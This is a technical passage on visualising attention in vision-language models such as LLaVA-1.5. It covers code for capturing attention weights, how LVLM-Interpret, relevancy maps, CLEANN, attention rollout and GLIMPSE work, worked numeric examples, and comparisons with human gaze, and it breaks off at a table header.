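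An LVLM user who keeps the KV cache can recompute any head's attention weights later, without choosing the head in advance. The cache already holds the keys with their positions encoded, so the hooks only need to save the vectors from which the model computes the queries. For the 100 rows that produced LLaVA-1.5's answer, these vectors take 26 MB across all 32 layers.

The row-sum test for stored weights does not work for recomputed weights, because softmax makes each row sum to 1 even if the program used the wrong position encoding or key head. If the fused kernel has returned the log-sum-exp L, the user can instead sum e^(s − L) over the row, where s is each recomputed score. The total will usually differ from 1 if the scores are wrong. The user can also multiply the recomputed weights by the values and compare the result with the fused kernel's output for that head.

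### Registering a custom attention function

With hooks, the user must reproduce the model's query and key calculations. A custom attention function avoids this because the library passes it the finished queries and keys. Hugging Face lets users register such a function under any name they choose. The function must return the attention output and may also return weights. The example below uses SDPA for the output and then computes one row of weights for the image.

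```python
import transformers
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward

saved = []

def capture(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    output, _ = sdpa_attention_forward(
        module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs)
    scores = query[:, :, -1:] @ key.transpose(2, 3) * module.scaling
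    weights = scores.float().softmax(-1)[..., image_columns]
    saved.append(weights.half().cpu())
    return output, None

transformers.AttentionInterface.register("capture", capture)
transformers.AttentionMaskInterface.register("capture", sdpa_mask)
```

The user loads LLaVA-1.5 with `attn_implementation={"text_config": "capture"}`, which applies the function to the language model only. Each call saves one layer's weights, so the list gains 32 entries for each generated token. The function applies the softmax to the whole row before selecting the image columns, so the image's share of attention is correct. The code works for a single prompt without padding. For models in which several query heads share a key head, the function must also repeat the keys to match the number of query heads.

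The last line is easy to forget, but without a mask function registered under the same name, the library passes no mask. Hugging Face warns that this can silently remove the causal rule, the exclusion of padding, the separation of texts packed into one sequence, and any limit on how far back a token may attend. The mistake may be especially hard to notice in a wrapper like this one, because SDPA can apply the causal rule itself and the damage may appear only when the user runs a padded batch. A function that computes whole prompt matrices must apply the causal rule itself whenever it receives no mask.

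A custom function can also save totals instead of individual weights. Attention outputs AV, so the function can call the fast code a second time with each image token's value replaced by 1 and each text token's value replaced by 0. The result is the total weight on the image, which is 0.32 in the changed shirt row.

Sun and colleagues describe collecting such totals inside the fused kernel, while the scores are still on the chip. They report that this adds less than 2 per cent to the running time and at most four stored numbers per layer. But HAP ranks individual image tokens, which requires at least one number per token, so the reported overhead may not cover everything the method needs.

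### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods, using the 100-token LLaVA-1.5 answer for the memory figures where possible.

| Method | Memory | Added time | What the user can inspect | Risk that the weights are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager attention throughout | 0.98 GB | Up to 18 per cent in the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Every weight | Low |
| Fast prefill, then eager attention | 0.14 GB | Probably small | Every row that produced a token | Low |
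| Recomputation from hooks | 26 MB, plus the KV cache | 0.8 ms for one head of π0.5 | Any head and answer row | Highest, because the user rebuilds the queries |
| Custom attention function | 118 MB for the image columns | One extra row of scores per layer and token | Whatever the function saved | Moderate, mainly from masks |
| Totals inside the fused kernel | Very little | Under 2 per cent, as reported | Totals only | Depends on new GPU code |

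Eager attention is the safest choice for a short prompt, because it returns the same weights that it multiplied by the values. But rounding differences can occasionally change the answer, and the map then describes a slightly different run from the one the user normally gets. Recomputation and custom functions still use the fast code to generate the answer, so they suit a deployed system that needs a map of its actual output. For long prompts or several high-resolution images, a custom function is probably the best compromise, after checking its weights against those from eager attention on a short example.

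### Closed models

All these methods require access to the model's code and parameters, so they do not work for closed models that a company runs on its own servers, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These services return text and sometimes token probabilities, but none is known to return attention weights. Running an open LVLM on the same image does not help, because its attention weights show how it produced its own answer. A user of a closed model can still change the image and compare the answers, and methods such as AnswerMap need no attention weights.

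## LVLM-Interpret: an interactive display of stored attention

LVLM-Interpret, the source of the shirt example, lets a user inspect stored attention weights without writing code. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues at Intel Labs and Microsoft Research Asia built it in 2024 with Gradio, a Python library for web interfaces. The user uploads an image and asks a question in a chat window, and the program stores the attention weights while the model responds. After the response, the user can open raw attention maps, relevancy maps that multiply the weights by gradients, and graphs of the image tokens that may have caused a particular word.

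### Selecting words, patches and heads

The raw attention display lets the user select one or more words of the answer and see which patches they attend to, or select patches and see how strongly each word of the answer attends to them. Both views use the same block of weights, with one row per answer token and one column per image token. The table gives invented weights for a single head.

| Word | Shirt patch | Wall patch | Everything else |
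|---|---|---|---|
| "man's" | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| "shirt" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| "yellow" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Selecting "shirt" and "yellow" together averages their rows, so the map shows 0.25 for the shirt patch and 0.075 for the wall. Selecting the shirt patch displays its column, which contains 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. The column view helps find words that give an object little attention, which a map of one word can't show. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues do not state whether the map for "yellow" uses the row that produced the word or the row computed one step later, so it is worth checking the code before comparing neighbouring words.

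The user also chooses a layer and a head. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 possible maps for every word. If each map peaked at a random patch and the shirt covered 5 per cent of the image, about 51 maps would peak on the shirt by chance. A map found by browsing until one looks right is therefore weak evidence. It is safer to choose a head using other images and then keep to it. The tool also shows average attention between the image and the words of the question and answer, which gives a starting point.

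Finally, the user can edit the image in the interface and ask again.

### What came from VL-InterpreT

Much of this design comes from *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Intel tool that displayed the attention of KD-VLP, a smaller vision-language transformer. The researchers first ran the model on 100 examples, stored its attention weights and hidden states (the vectors at each position after each layer), and loaded the files into the interface. A later version of the tool ran the model live on the user's own images and text. LVLM-Interpret kept the selection of words, patches and heads and put it in a chat interface.

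VL-InterpreT also displayed which words an image patch attends to. In LLaVA-1.5, that view would be empty for the words of a question, because the causal mask prevents image patches from attending to text that comes after them.

VL-InterpreT could also rank heads by a chosen measure. For one measure, Aflalo and colleagues took each head's map for a word that referred to a person and compared it with the person's outline, taken from a separate segmentation model. The average correlation was below 0.1 in early layers and above 0.5 in middle and later ones. Ranking is a more systematic way to choose a head than browsing, and the published description of LVLM-Interpret doesn't include a similar function.

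Aflalo and colleagues used the maps to suggest causes for wrong answers. In one example, the model answered "white" when asked the colour of a maroon outfit, and the map was bright over some white feathers. This suggests that the model found the wrong object, but the map alone can't confirm it, since the model might have answered "white" without the feathers.

### Supported models and present state

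Ben Melech Stan and colleagues say LVLM-Interpret works with any LVLM whose language model is a transformer. Their published examples all use LLaVA-1.5-7B. Other models would probably need changes to the code, particularly if their image grid varies in size, as it does in Qwen3-VL.

The code was not public at first. When bluebluebluedd asked about it in the Hugging Face discussion *Any plan for open-source "LVLM-Intrepret"?*, Intel's developers replied that it was under compliance review, and they later posted a link to the GitHub repository. The project page by Ben Melech Stan and colleagues links to the code, a demo and a video. It is less certain that anyone will keep the tool working with new models and library versions. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel shutters open-source evangelism program and archives key community projects* that Intel has been discontinuing or archiving open-source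 projects during a restructuring.

### How a relevancy map is computed

A raw attention map does not distinguish weights that raise the score of the chosen word from those that lower it or the many that hardly affect it. LVLM-Interpret computes its relevancy maps with a method from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). This method uses gradients to correct for these differences, then traces the result through the layers.

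For each layer, the program first combines the heads into one matrix:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

A is a head's attention matrix. ∇A is the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the chosen word's score would change if that weight alone increased. The operator ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative products with 0. A large weight with a gradient near 0 therefore contributes almost nothing. Chefer and colleagues point out that heads differ in importance, so a plain average over them would distort the map.

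The program keeps a running relevance matrix R, which starts as the identity matrix: each token has a relevance of 1 to itself and 0 to every other token. From the first layer to the last, the program updates it by the rule

R ← R + ĀR

The product ĀR is needed because a token may already contain information from other tokens by the time it reaches a later layer. The first R on the right-hand side keeps the previous value, just as a transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector.

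The smallest example has two tokens, one from the shirt in the image and one for the word "is". The model has two layers with two heads each. The table shows the row for "is", which produces "yellow". The weights and gradients are invented.

| | Weight on image | Gradient | Product kept | Weight on "is" | Gradient | Product kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
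| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, mean | | | 0.20 | | | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, mean | | | 0.05 | | | 0.50 |

The image token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. Suppose its gradient in layer 1 is 0.2 in both heads. In layer 2 its gradient must be 0, because the model does not use the last layer's output at that position to predict "yellow". The two matrices, with the image token first, are then:

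Ā₁ = [0.20, 0; 0.20, 0.10]

Ā₂ = [0, 0; 0.05, 0.50]

After layer 1, R is the identity plus Ā₁, or [1.20, 0; 0.20, 1.10]. The update in layer 2 gives the row for "is":

Relevance of the image token: 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.36

Relevance of "is": 1.10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.50 × 1.10 = 1.65

The first layer contributes 0.20 of the 0.36, and the direct connection in the second layer contributes 0.06. The other 0.10 comes from "is" attending to itself in the second layer, after it has taken in information about the shirt. A raw map of the last layer would not show this route, which resembles the indirect route that Neo and colleagues' blocking experiment suggested.

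In LLaVA-1.5, the program takes the 576 image entries from the relevant row, arranges them in a 24×24 grid and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. LLaVA needs only one of the update rules given by Chefer and colleagues because it processes image and text tokens in a single sequence. The other rules are for models with cross-attention.

Computing the maps takes more memory than storing the attention weights alone, because it also requires gradients. A backward pass from the chosen word produces these gradients, which take up another 0.84 GB at half precision for the 640-token prompt.

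The method has two weaknesses that affect how to read the maps. First, the gradient describes the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but softmax weights must sum to one, so a weight cannot change alone. A large change may also have a different effect from a small one. Second, dropping negative products removes evidence against a word, so a part of the photograph that lowers the score of "yellow" can look as dark as a part that had no effect.

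Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on models that classify images or choose answers, not on LVLMs that write text. Deletion tests on such LVLMs came later. GLIMPSE, a newer method for LVLMs, also weights attention by gradients.

### Searching for a cause with CLEANN

The third display searches for a small group of image tokens whose removal would change the answer. It uses CLEANN ("causal explanations from attention in neural networks"), which Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) developed in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* for models that process text and lists of films.

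CLEANN uses the attention weights to decide which groups of image tokens to try first, because testing every group is impractical. Even 50 tokens form 19,600 groups of three and more than 2 million groups of five.

In LVLM-Interpret, the search begins with the 50 image tokens that receive the most attention for the chosen word. These become the nodes of a graph, together with the word itself. The program then takes the attention matrix A of the last layer and calculates C = AAᵀ. An entry of C is large when two tokens distribute their attention in similar ways. Dividing by the diagonal entries turns it into a correlation:

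ρᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / √(Cᵢᵢ Cⱼⱼ)

Two tokens may correlate only because both are related to a third, so the program also calculates partial correlations, which remove the influence of other tokens. With one other token k, the formula is:

ρᵢⱼ·ₖ = (ρᵢⱼ − ρᵢₖ ρⱼₖ) / √((1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²))

Suppose "yellow" has a correlation of 0.8 with a shirt patch and 0.4 with a wall patch, and the two patches have a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation between "yellow" and the wall patch is then 0, because 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The program removes the direct link between them, leaving the wall patch connected to "yellow" only through the shirt patch.

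Many such tests produce a graph in which some links have a direction and others remain undetermined. A link with arrowheads at both ends indicates a hidden common cause. CLEANN draws a tree of the possible routes to "yellow" and searches outward from it. It first tries single tokens linked directly to the word, then larger groups that reach further into the tree. A token further out can join a group only if the group also includes the tokens on its route to the word.

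The original method removes each group from the input in turn and reruns the model, stopping at the first group whose removal changes the prediction. Rohekar and colleagues tested this on film reviews that BERT, a text model, had classified as positive or negative. For reviews of 60 tokens, CLEANN removed 3.5 tokens on average to change the classification, compared with 13.1 for a search guided directly by attention weights and 6.4 for an improved version of that search. The graph therefore helped find shorter explanations, at least in BERT.

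LVLM-Interpret displays the groups at different search distances and lets the user enlarge or shrink the explaining set. For the word "yellow", Ben Melech Stan and colleagues show the 50 starting tokens and the groups that the search selected at head 24. They do not report removing any of these groups and running LLaVA again. Without this test, the groups are only candidates for an explanation, and the example does not justify calling them "causal".

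There are also reasons to doubt that the graph carries over from BERT to LLaVA. Rohekar and colleagues assume that the last layer's output at each position represents the token at that position, as it does when a model learns to fill in masked words. LLaVA instead learns to predict the next token. It discards the last layer's outputs at the image positions, but the links between patches depend on the rows of the attention matrix for those positions.

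The correlations can also be misleadingly high. Language models often put most of a row's weight on the first token of the prompt. If two rows each give that token 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on different patches, their correlation is still 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The 50 starting tokens also come from raw attention, so CLEANN cannot find the patch that determined the answer if it is not among them.

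### The truck and the shirt

Ben Melech Stan and colleagues tried LVLM-Interpret on images from MMVP, a benchmark of pictures that the CLIP vision encoder has trouble with. In one example, they showed LLaVA-1.5-7B an image of a garbage truck and asked about its door in two ways. The model answered "Yes, the door is open" to one question and "Yes, the door is closed" to the other. For both "open" and "closed", the text tokens had more relevance than the image tokens.

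The shirt gave the opposite result. The answer changed to match the edited colour but stayed "yellow" when the researchers only rephrased the question. The image tokens had more relevance than the text tokens. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues conclude that LLaVA is easier to manipulate through wording when the relevance of the image is low. In Intel's public description of the tool, Shao-Yen Tseng, one of the developers, goes further and presents the truck as a case of the model "not looking" at the image.

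The contradictory answers are good evidence by themselves, because at least one must be wrong and the model's choice between them evidently depended on the wording. The relevancy scores are harder to interpret. The word "open" or "closed" probably appeared in the question, so the model could copy it even when the answer was correct. "Yellow" did not appear in "What colour is the man's shirt?", so the model had to get it from the image or guess. A difference in relevance between the two cases may therefore reflect copying rather than neglect of the image. A user could distinguish these explanations by asking "Is the man's shirt yellow?" If text relevance is high for this question too, but the model correctly answers "no" after the shirt is painted green, then high text relevance does not mean that the model ignored the image.

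Discarding negative products is a particular problem in the truck example. If the door is closed, the image should lower the score of "open". The wording may have outweighed this evidence, but the relevancy map omits the evidence entirely, so the image looks irrelevant even though it lowered the answer's score.

The comparison also depends on how the program combines the scores. Suppose the relevance adds up to 0.6 over 576 image tokens and 0.2 over 64 text tokens. The image's total is three times the text's, but the average text token has three times the relevance of the average image token. The starting value of 1 can also affect the comparison. In the two-token example, including it lowers the image's share from 36 to 18 per cent. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues compare image and text relevance in bar plots but do not state how they calculated the bars.

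Two chosen examples are not enough to establish how often low image relevance goes with unstable answers, and the paper does not quantitatively test whether the maps are faithful. A direct test would be to calculate the relevance for every MMVP question, rephrase the questions, and check whether answers with low image relevance change more often.

### Testing a map by editing the image

The editing function is probably the most useful part of LVLM-Interpret for deciding whether to trust a map. In the truck example, the user can paint over the door and ask both questions again. If the model still answers "open" to one and "closed" to the other, the visible state of the door made no difference to either answer. If either answer changes, the door may have had some influence despite its low relevance.

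The same function allows a simple deletion test, which compares the effect of covering the highlighted region with that of covering a random region of the same size. Several random regions are better than one, since a single region may happen to contain something important. Each question should start a new conversation so that the previous answer is not in the prompt. For a CLEANN explanation, the user should also cover the patches around the selected ones, because the vision encoder spreads information between neighbours.

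The colour painted over a region can itself affect the answer. If a black rectangle covers the shirt, the model may answer "black", which confirms that it used that part of the image but does not show what it would have answered without any colour there. Filling the region with the surrounding background avoids this, although the result may still look unnatural. An unchanged answer is also inconclusive, because the score of "yellow" may have dropped sharply while remaining the highest. The scores from generate() would show this drop.

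A successful edit is evidence that the highlighted region affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the head behind the map does. Any head whose map is bright over the shirt would pass the same test, including one that contributes nothing to the answer. To tell these heads apart, a researcher has to block each head's attention to the shirt separately, and the published version of LVLM-Interpret has no function for this.

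## Heat maps for single words: from attention weights to image regions

A heat map for the word "yellow" starts as one row of attention weights and ends as colours over a photograph. In between, a program makes several choices that can change which part of the photograph looks brightest. For LLaVA-1.5, the steps are:

1. Take the row that produced the word. For "yellow", its query token is "is".
2. Keep the 576 image columns.
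3. Choose one head, or combine several heads and layers.
4. Arrange the weights in the 24×24 grid. Token k, counting from 0, goes in row ⌊k/24⌋ and column k mod 24.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by blending neighbouring cells.
6. Rescale the values so that they run from 0 to 1.
7. Convert the values to colours and lay them over the photograph.

The code below carries out the first five steps for generated token `t`, using the weights that `generate()` stored in `out`. It averages over all heads and layers and also calculates the image's average share of the attention.

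```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

maps = torch.stack([a[0, :, -1][:, image_columns].float()
                    for a in out.attentions[t]])
share = maps.sum(-1).mean()
grid = maps.mean(dim=(0, 1)).reshape(1, 1, 24, 24)
heat = F.interpolate(grid, size=(480, 480), mode="bilinear")[0, 0]
```

The size of 480×480 suits a 640×480-pixel photograph because LLaVA-1.5 processes only the central square. Each token then covers 20×20 pixels of the original, and the grid starts 80 pixels from the left edge. Token 288 is in row 12, column 0, so it covers pixels 80 to 100 across and 240 to 260 down. A program that stretches the grid over the whole photograph would draw this token at the left edge, outside the area the model received.

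Colour can also mislead. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), which makes heat maps for questions about charts, uses a rainbow scale from dark blue to red because it is the norm for these maps, though it acknowledges that such scales are controversial. Equal steps in weight don't look equal on a rainbow scale, and the bright yellow band can look like the edge of an object. A scale that only gets lighter avoids this. Any overlay also tints the image beneath it, so a viewer checking the colour of a shirt needs the original photograph next to the map.

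### How averaging and rescaling change the picture

Suppose an image has four patches, in a 2×2 grid, and the model has two heads. The table gives invented weights for the word "yellow". The last column shows the average of the two heads after dividing each head's weights by that head's total on the image.

| Patch | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky, top left | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
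| Wall, top right | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.21 |
| Ground, bottom left | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Shirt, bottom right | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.045 | 0.38 |
| Whole image | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Head 1 gives the shirt nine times as much weight as any other patch. In the plain average, the shirt ties for last place because head 2 puts much more weight on the image overall. Dividing before averaging makes the shirt the brightest patch, but it also gives a head that puts little weight on the image the same influence as one that puts nearly all its weight there, so it is not always the better choice. The difference between the two heads is visible only in their separate maps.

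Rescaling, however, can hide how much of a word's attention is on the image. If "The" has only 2 per cent of its attention there and "yellow" has 45 per cent, but both spread it across the image in the same proportions, their rescaled heat maps will look the same.

| Patch | "yellow" | "The" | Either word, divided by its own maximum | "The", divided by the maximum for "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
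| Sky | 0.225 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Wall | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Ground | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Shirt | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

If the program scales each map to its own maximum, the two pictures are identical. Many programs also subtract the minimum, which exaggerates small differences. In a 576-token map where every weight lies between 0.0017 and 0.0018, the colours would then run from dark blue to red.

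Using the same scale for every word of an answer keeps the differences between words visible, but one word with a very bright patch can turn the other maps almost black. The simplest option is to print the image's share of the attention next to each map. VLM-Visualizer, a small open-source tool by zjysteven, plots this share for every word. *Visualizing the attention of vision-language models* (zjysteven, 2024) gives the example of a picture of program code that prints the names of three fruits. When LLaVA-1.5 generated "apple", about 45 per cent of its attention was on the image, and the share peaked at each of the three names.

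### Merged patches, tiles and changing grids

Newer LVLMs make the fourth step harder. In the Qwen models that merge each 2×2 block of patches into one token, all four patches receive the same weight, and the grid's shape depends on the image's. At 28×28 pixels per token, an image 1,120 pixels wide and 560 high has 40 columns and 20 rows, or 800 tokens. If a program swaps the two numbers, the reshaping still runs without an error, because 20 × 40 is also 800, but the map is scrambled. Hugging Face's image processor returns the grid's height and width in `image_grid_thw`, but it counts patches before merging, so the program has to halve both.

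Other models cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately. The tokens arrive tile by tile, so the program must rebuild each tile's grid and then arrange the tiles as they were in the image. Many of these models also receive a thumbnail of the whole image, so the shirt has two sets of tokens, and a map drawn only from the tiles leaves out any attention on the thumbnail.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) handled both designs in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. For Molmo 7B-D, an open LVLM that divides an image into a 3×3 arrangement of overlapping crops, they removed the overlapping margins and assembled a single 28×28 grid. For Qwen3.5 9B, the grid was 8×8 on one set of photographs and 13×13 on another. Each cell in an 8×8 grid covers a sixty-fourth of the picture, which can easily include both a face and the wall behind it.

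### Adding up every head and layer

Adding up the attention from all heads avoids having to choose one. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) do this in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* to study how LVLMs read charts and other data visualisations. For each answer token, they sum the language model's attention on the image tokens across every head and layer, map the totals back to the vision encoder's patch grid, and overlay them on the chart. The method is fast because it needs no gradients, and a user can check whether the model attended to the relevant bar or label while it wrote a number.

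Unlike browsing, using a fixed sum prevents people from picking whichever of the 1,024 maps looks right. But the sum counts every head equally, including heads whose values contribute almost nothing to the output. Heads that put a lot of weight on the image dominate the total, as head 2 did in the example.

Hutchinson and her co-authors claim in their abstract that a deletion metric validates the maps' causal faithfulness. The abstract doesn't name the models or data, or give figures for the effect or a random comparison, so the claim is hard to assess on its own. *AnswerMap* (2026), which also uses a deletion test, reaches a less favourable conclusion about attention maps.

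The 2025 study of charts multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, discards the negative gradients, and adds the results over a user-selected range of layers. Its researchers also tried multiplying the layers together but preferred the sum because it "captured more interesting artifacts". This judgement is about how the maps look, so it doesn't establish which version better reflects what the model did.

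### Tracing attention back to the patches

A sum over layers treats a weight in layer 20 as if the image token still held only what it held at the start. Attention rollout tries to correct for this. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed it in 2020 for text models. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I, and multiplies the layers together:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁, where Â = ½A + ½I

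The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's existing vector forward. Weighting the attention matrix and the identity matrix by one half each assumes that the attention output and the existing vector contribute equally at every position in every layer. Rollout also leaves out the values and the small network that follows attention in each layer.

The two-token example used for the relevancy maps shows how much depends on this assumption. Averaged over its two heads, the word "is" put 0.70 of its weight on the image token in layer 1 and 0.225 in layer 2. With equal halves, the rows for "is" become:

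Layer 1: 0.35 on the image, 0.65 on "is"

Layer 2: 0.1125 on the image, 0.8875 on "is"

Rollout therefore gives the image 0.1125 + 0.8875 × 0.35 = 0.42 of the total. If the existing vector actually supplied nine-tenths of each layer's result, the same calculation would give the image only 0.09. The attention weights don't show which proportion is right.

A causal mask adds to the difficulty because each multiplication can only leave weight where it is or move it to an earlier position. Over dozens of layers, the weight drifts towards the beginning of the prompt, whatever the question.

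VLM-Visualizer extends the tracing into the vision encoder. zjysteven writes that the tool combines the attention weights of the language model with those of the encoder, and the natural way to do so is to multiply them:

m = aB

Here a is the word's row of weights on the image tokens, and B is an encoder attention matrix, each row of which gives one patch's attention weights over all the patches. Suppose a word attends only to the shirt's token, and the encoder's row for that token has 0.3 on the shirt, 0.5 on the sky and 0.1 on each of the other two patches. The map would be brightest over the sky. Mixing in the identity matrix, as rollout does, would raise the shirt's value to 0.65 and lower the sky's to 0.25, making the shirt brightest.

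zjysteven describes the tool as a work in progress that may not be the most rigorous implementation, and it supports only LLaVA-1.5. In the fruit example, the maps were brighter over the right words, but some seemingly random areas stayed bright throughout, which is typical of attention sinks.

### Does an image token still stand for its patch?

If the encoder moved most of an object's information to other positions, a plain map of the language model's attention would highlight the wrong parts of the image, and a correction like VLM-Visualizer's would be necessary. Neo and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this happens in LLaVA-1.5. They removed either the object's tokens and their neighbours or one of several other groups of tokens, and counted how often the object disappeared from the model's description.

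| Tokens removed | Average number | Object no longer named |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens | 12.6 | 33% |
| The same, with immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% |
| The same, with neighbours up to two tokens away | 60 | 77% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5% |

Some vision encoders appear to store information about the whole image in register tokens, which are background tokens with unusually large vectors. Removing these tokens had little effect, which suggests that LLaVA doesn't depend on them to recognise an object. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were only about three register tokens per image.

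The first two rows matter more for reading a map. The model still named the object in its description two times out of three when only the object's own tokens were removed, so much of the information needed to name the object was also available next to it. A bright cell just outside the shirt may therefore carry information about the shirt. Neo and colleagues also translated the vectors at the image positions into words after each layer of the language model and found that they increasingly matched what was in the image, so the positions remain meaningful deeper in the model.

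The experiment included only photographs in which the model stopped identifying the object once the researchers hid it with noise. That excludes cases where the model could identify the object from its surroundings, and information is most likely to be spread out in those cases. A token's position is probably a worse guide for questions about the weather or the mood of a scene.

ColPali, a model that searches for document pages, produces a related kind of map, which shows how similar each image patch is to each word of a query. A later paper, *Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard), found these maps fragile and often misleading. The finding doesn't carry over directly to attention maps, because ColPali's maps measure similarity, but both kinds assume that a vector at a patch's position describes that patch.

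### One map for a whole answer

An answer of 50 words has 50 maps, and a plain average gives "the" as much influence as "yellow". GLIMPSE, which Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, developed for LVLMs, weights the words before combining them. It first computes a relevance matrix for each word in much the same way as Chefer and colleagues, but gives some heads and layers more influence than others. The map for the whole answer is then:

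map = Σ βₜ Rₜ, where βₜ = pₜaₜ / Σ pₖaₖ

Rₜ is the relevance of the image tokens to word t, pₜ is the probability the model gave that word, and aₜ is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it. A word counts more if the model gave it a high probability and if it relates to the question.

Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.95 and a question relevance of 0.01, while "yellow" has 0.60 and 0.10. The products are 0.0095 and 0.060, so "yellow" contributes 86 per cent of the combined map. If the model had given "yellow" a probability of 0.20, the word's share would drop to 68 per cent.

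This weighting makes the combined map cleaner, but it also fades out the words a user may most want to check. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-32B described several dishes of food and wrongly mentioned noodles. The map for "noodles" was bright over an area that contained nothing like noodles, but this map contributed little to the combined one because the model's confidence in the word was low. A user looking for errors should therefore also check the maps for individual words. Each map requires its own backward pass through the model, so the time to compute them all grows with the length of the answer.

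Shen compared GLIMPSE with other methods on photographs from VQA-HAT, a dataset in which people sharpened the parts of a blurred image they needed to answer a question. The table gives each method's rank correlation with these human maps and two scores for how much the patches it highlights affect the model's confidence. The deletion score is the average confidence the model keeps in its answer as the 30 per cent of patches brightest on the heat map are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average confidence it regains as those patches are restored to a blurred image, so higher is better.

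| Map | Correlation with human maps | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers and words | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| The same method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

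The raw attention map is almost the same as the sum that Hutchinson and her co-authors use, apart from the averaging over words. Raw attention did much better than rollout on the deletion test and clearly worse than GLIMPSE. Shen reports no scores for random maps, so we can't tell from the table whether raw attention beats chance. Rollout's poor scores fit the problems described above. The relevancy method behind LVLM-Interpret did nearly as badly as rollout until Shen limited it to the last 12 layers, which is a reason to be cautious about LVLM-Interpret's maps of deep models.

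Much of GLIMPSE's agreement with human maps depends on a factor that gives later layers more weight. With Shen's setting and the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, this factor alone gives the last layer about 300,000 times the weight of the first. Removing it lowered the correlation with human maps from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen reports the settings that gave the best scores, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning. He also suggests instructing the model to locate the important regions before it answers, which can make the maps more concentrated. But this instruction changes the prompt, so the map no longer explains the answer the user would have received without it.

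### Comparing maps with human gaze

Two studies from 2026 compared attention maps with eye tracking. Christian and colleagues recorded 49 people looking at 200 photographs. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers averaged each head's attention over the words that Molmo and Qwen3.5 generated. They selected the head that best matched human gaze on four-fifths of the images and scored it on the rest, so that a chance match during selection would not inflate the scores.

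The table gives the results as a percentage of the agreement between two people. In the last two columns, the researchers corrected for people's tendency to look at the centre. The CNN-LSTM is a small captioning model of an older type that they trained themselves.

| Map | Person's attention | Scene description | Person's attention, centre removed | Scene description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
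| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| CNN-LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

These percentages look high partly because people agree so little. The correlation between two people's maps was about 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other, and Molmo's score of 86 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. The average gaze on the other photographs, which contains no information about the photograph being tested, matched Molmo on scene descriptions and scored far higher than Qwen3.5. But Molmo kept most of its score when the researchers removed the centre effect, so its maps contain information about the particular image.

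The CNN-LSTM shows that the colours need careful reading, since a vague map can get a high score. The model spread its attention almost evenly over all 196 patches but still scored 89 per cent, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches. Blurring the maps of the four captioning models that the researchers trained also raised every score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points.

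Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared attention with what the models wrote. He asked Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B for the coordinates of places they would examine in 4,887 photographs during two tasks, searching for an object and memorising the scene. He turned the coordinates from 20 answers per photograph into a map and correlated it with the gaze of people who had done the same task. He made a second map from the attention weights.

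| Model and photographs | Search: answers | Search: attention | Memorising: answers | Memorising: attention |
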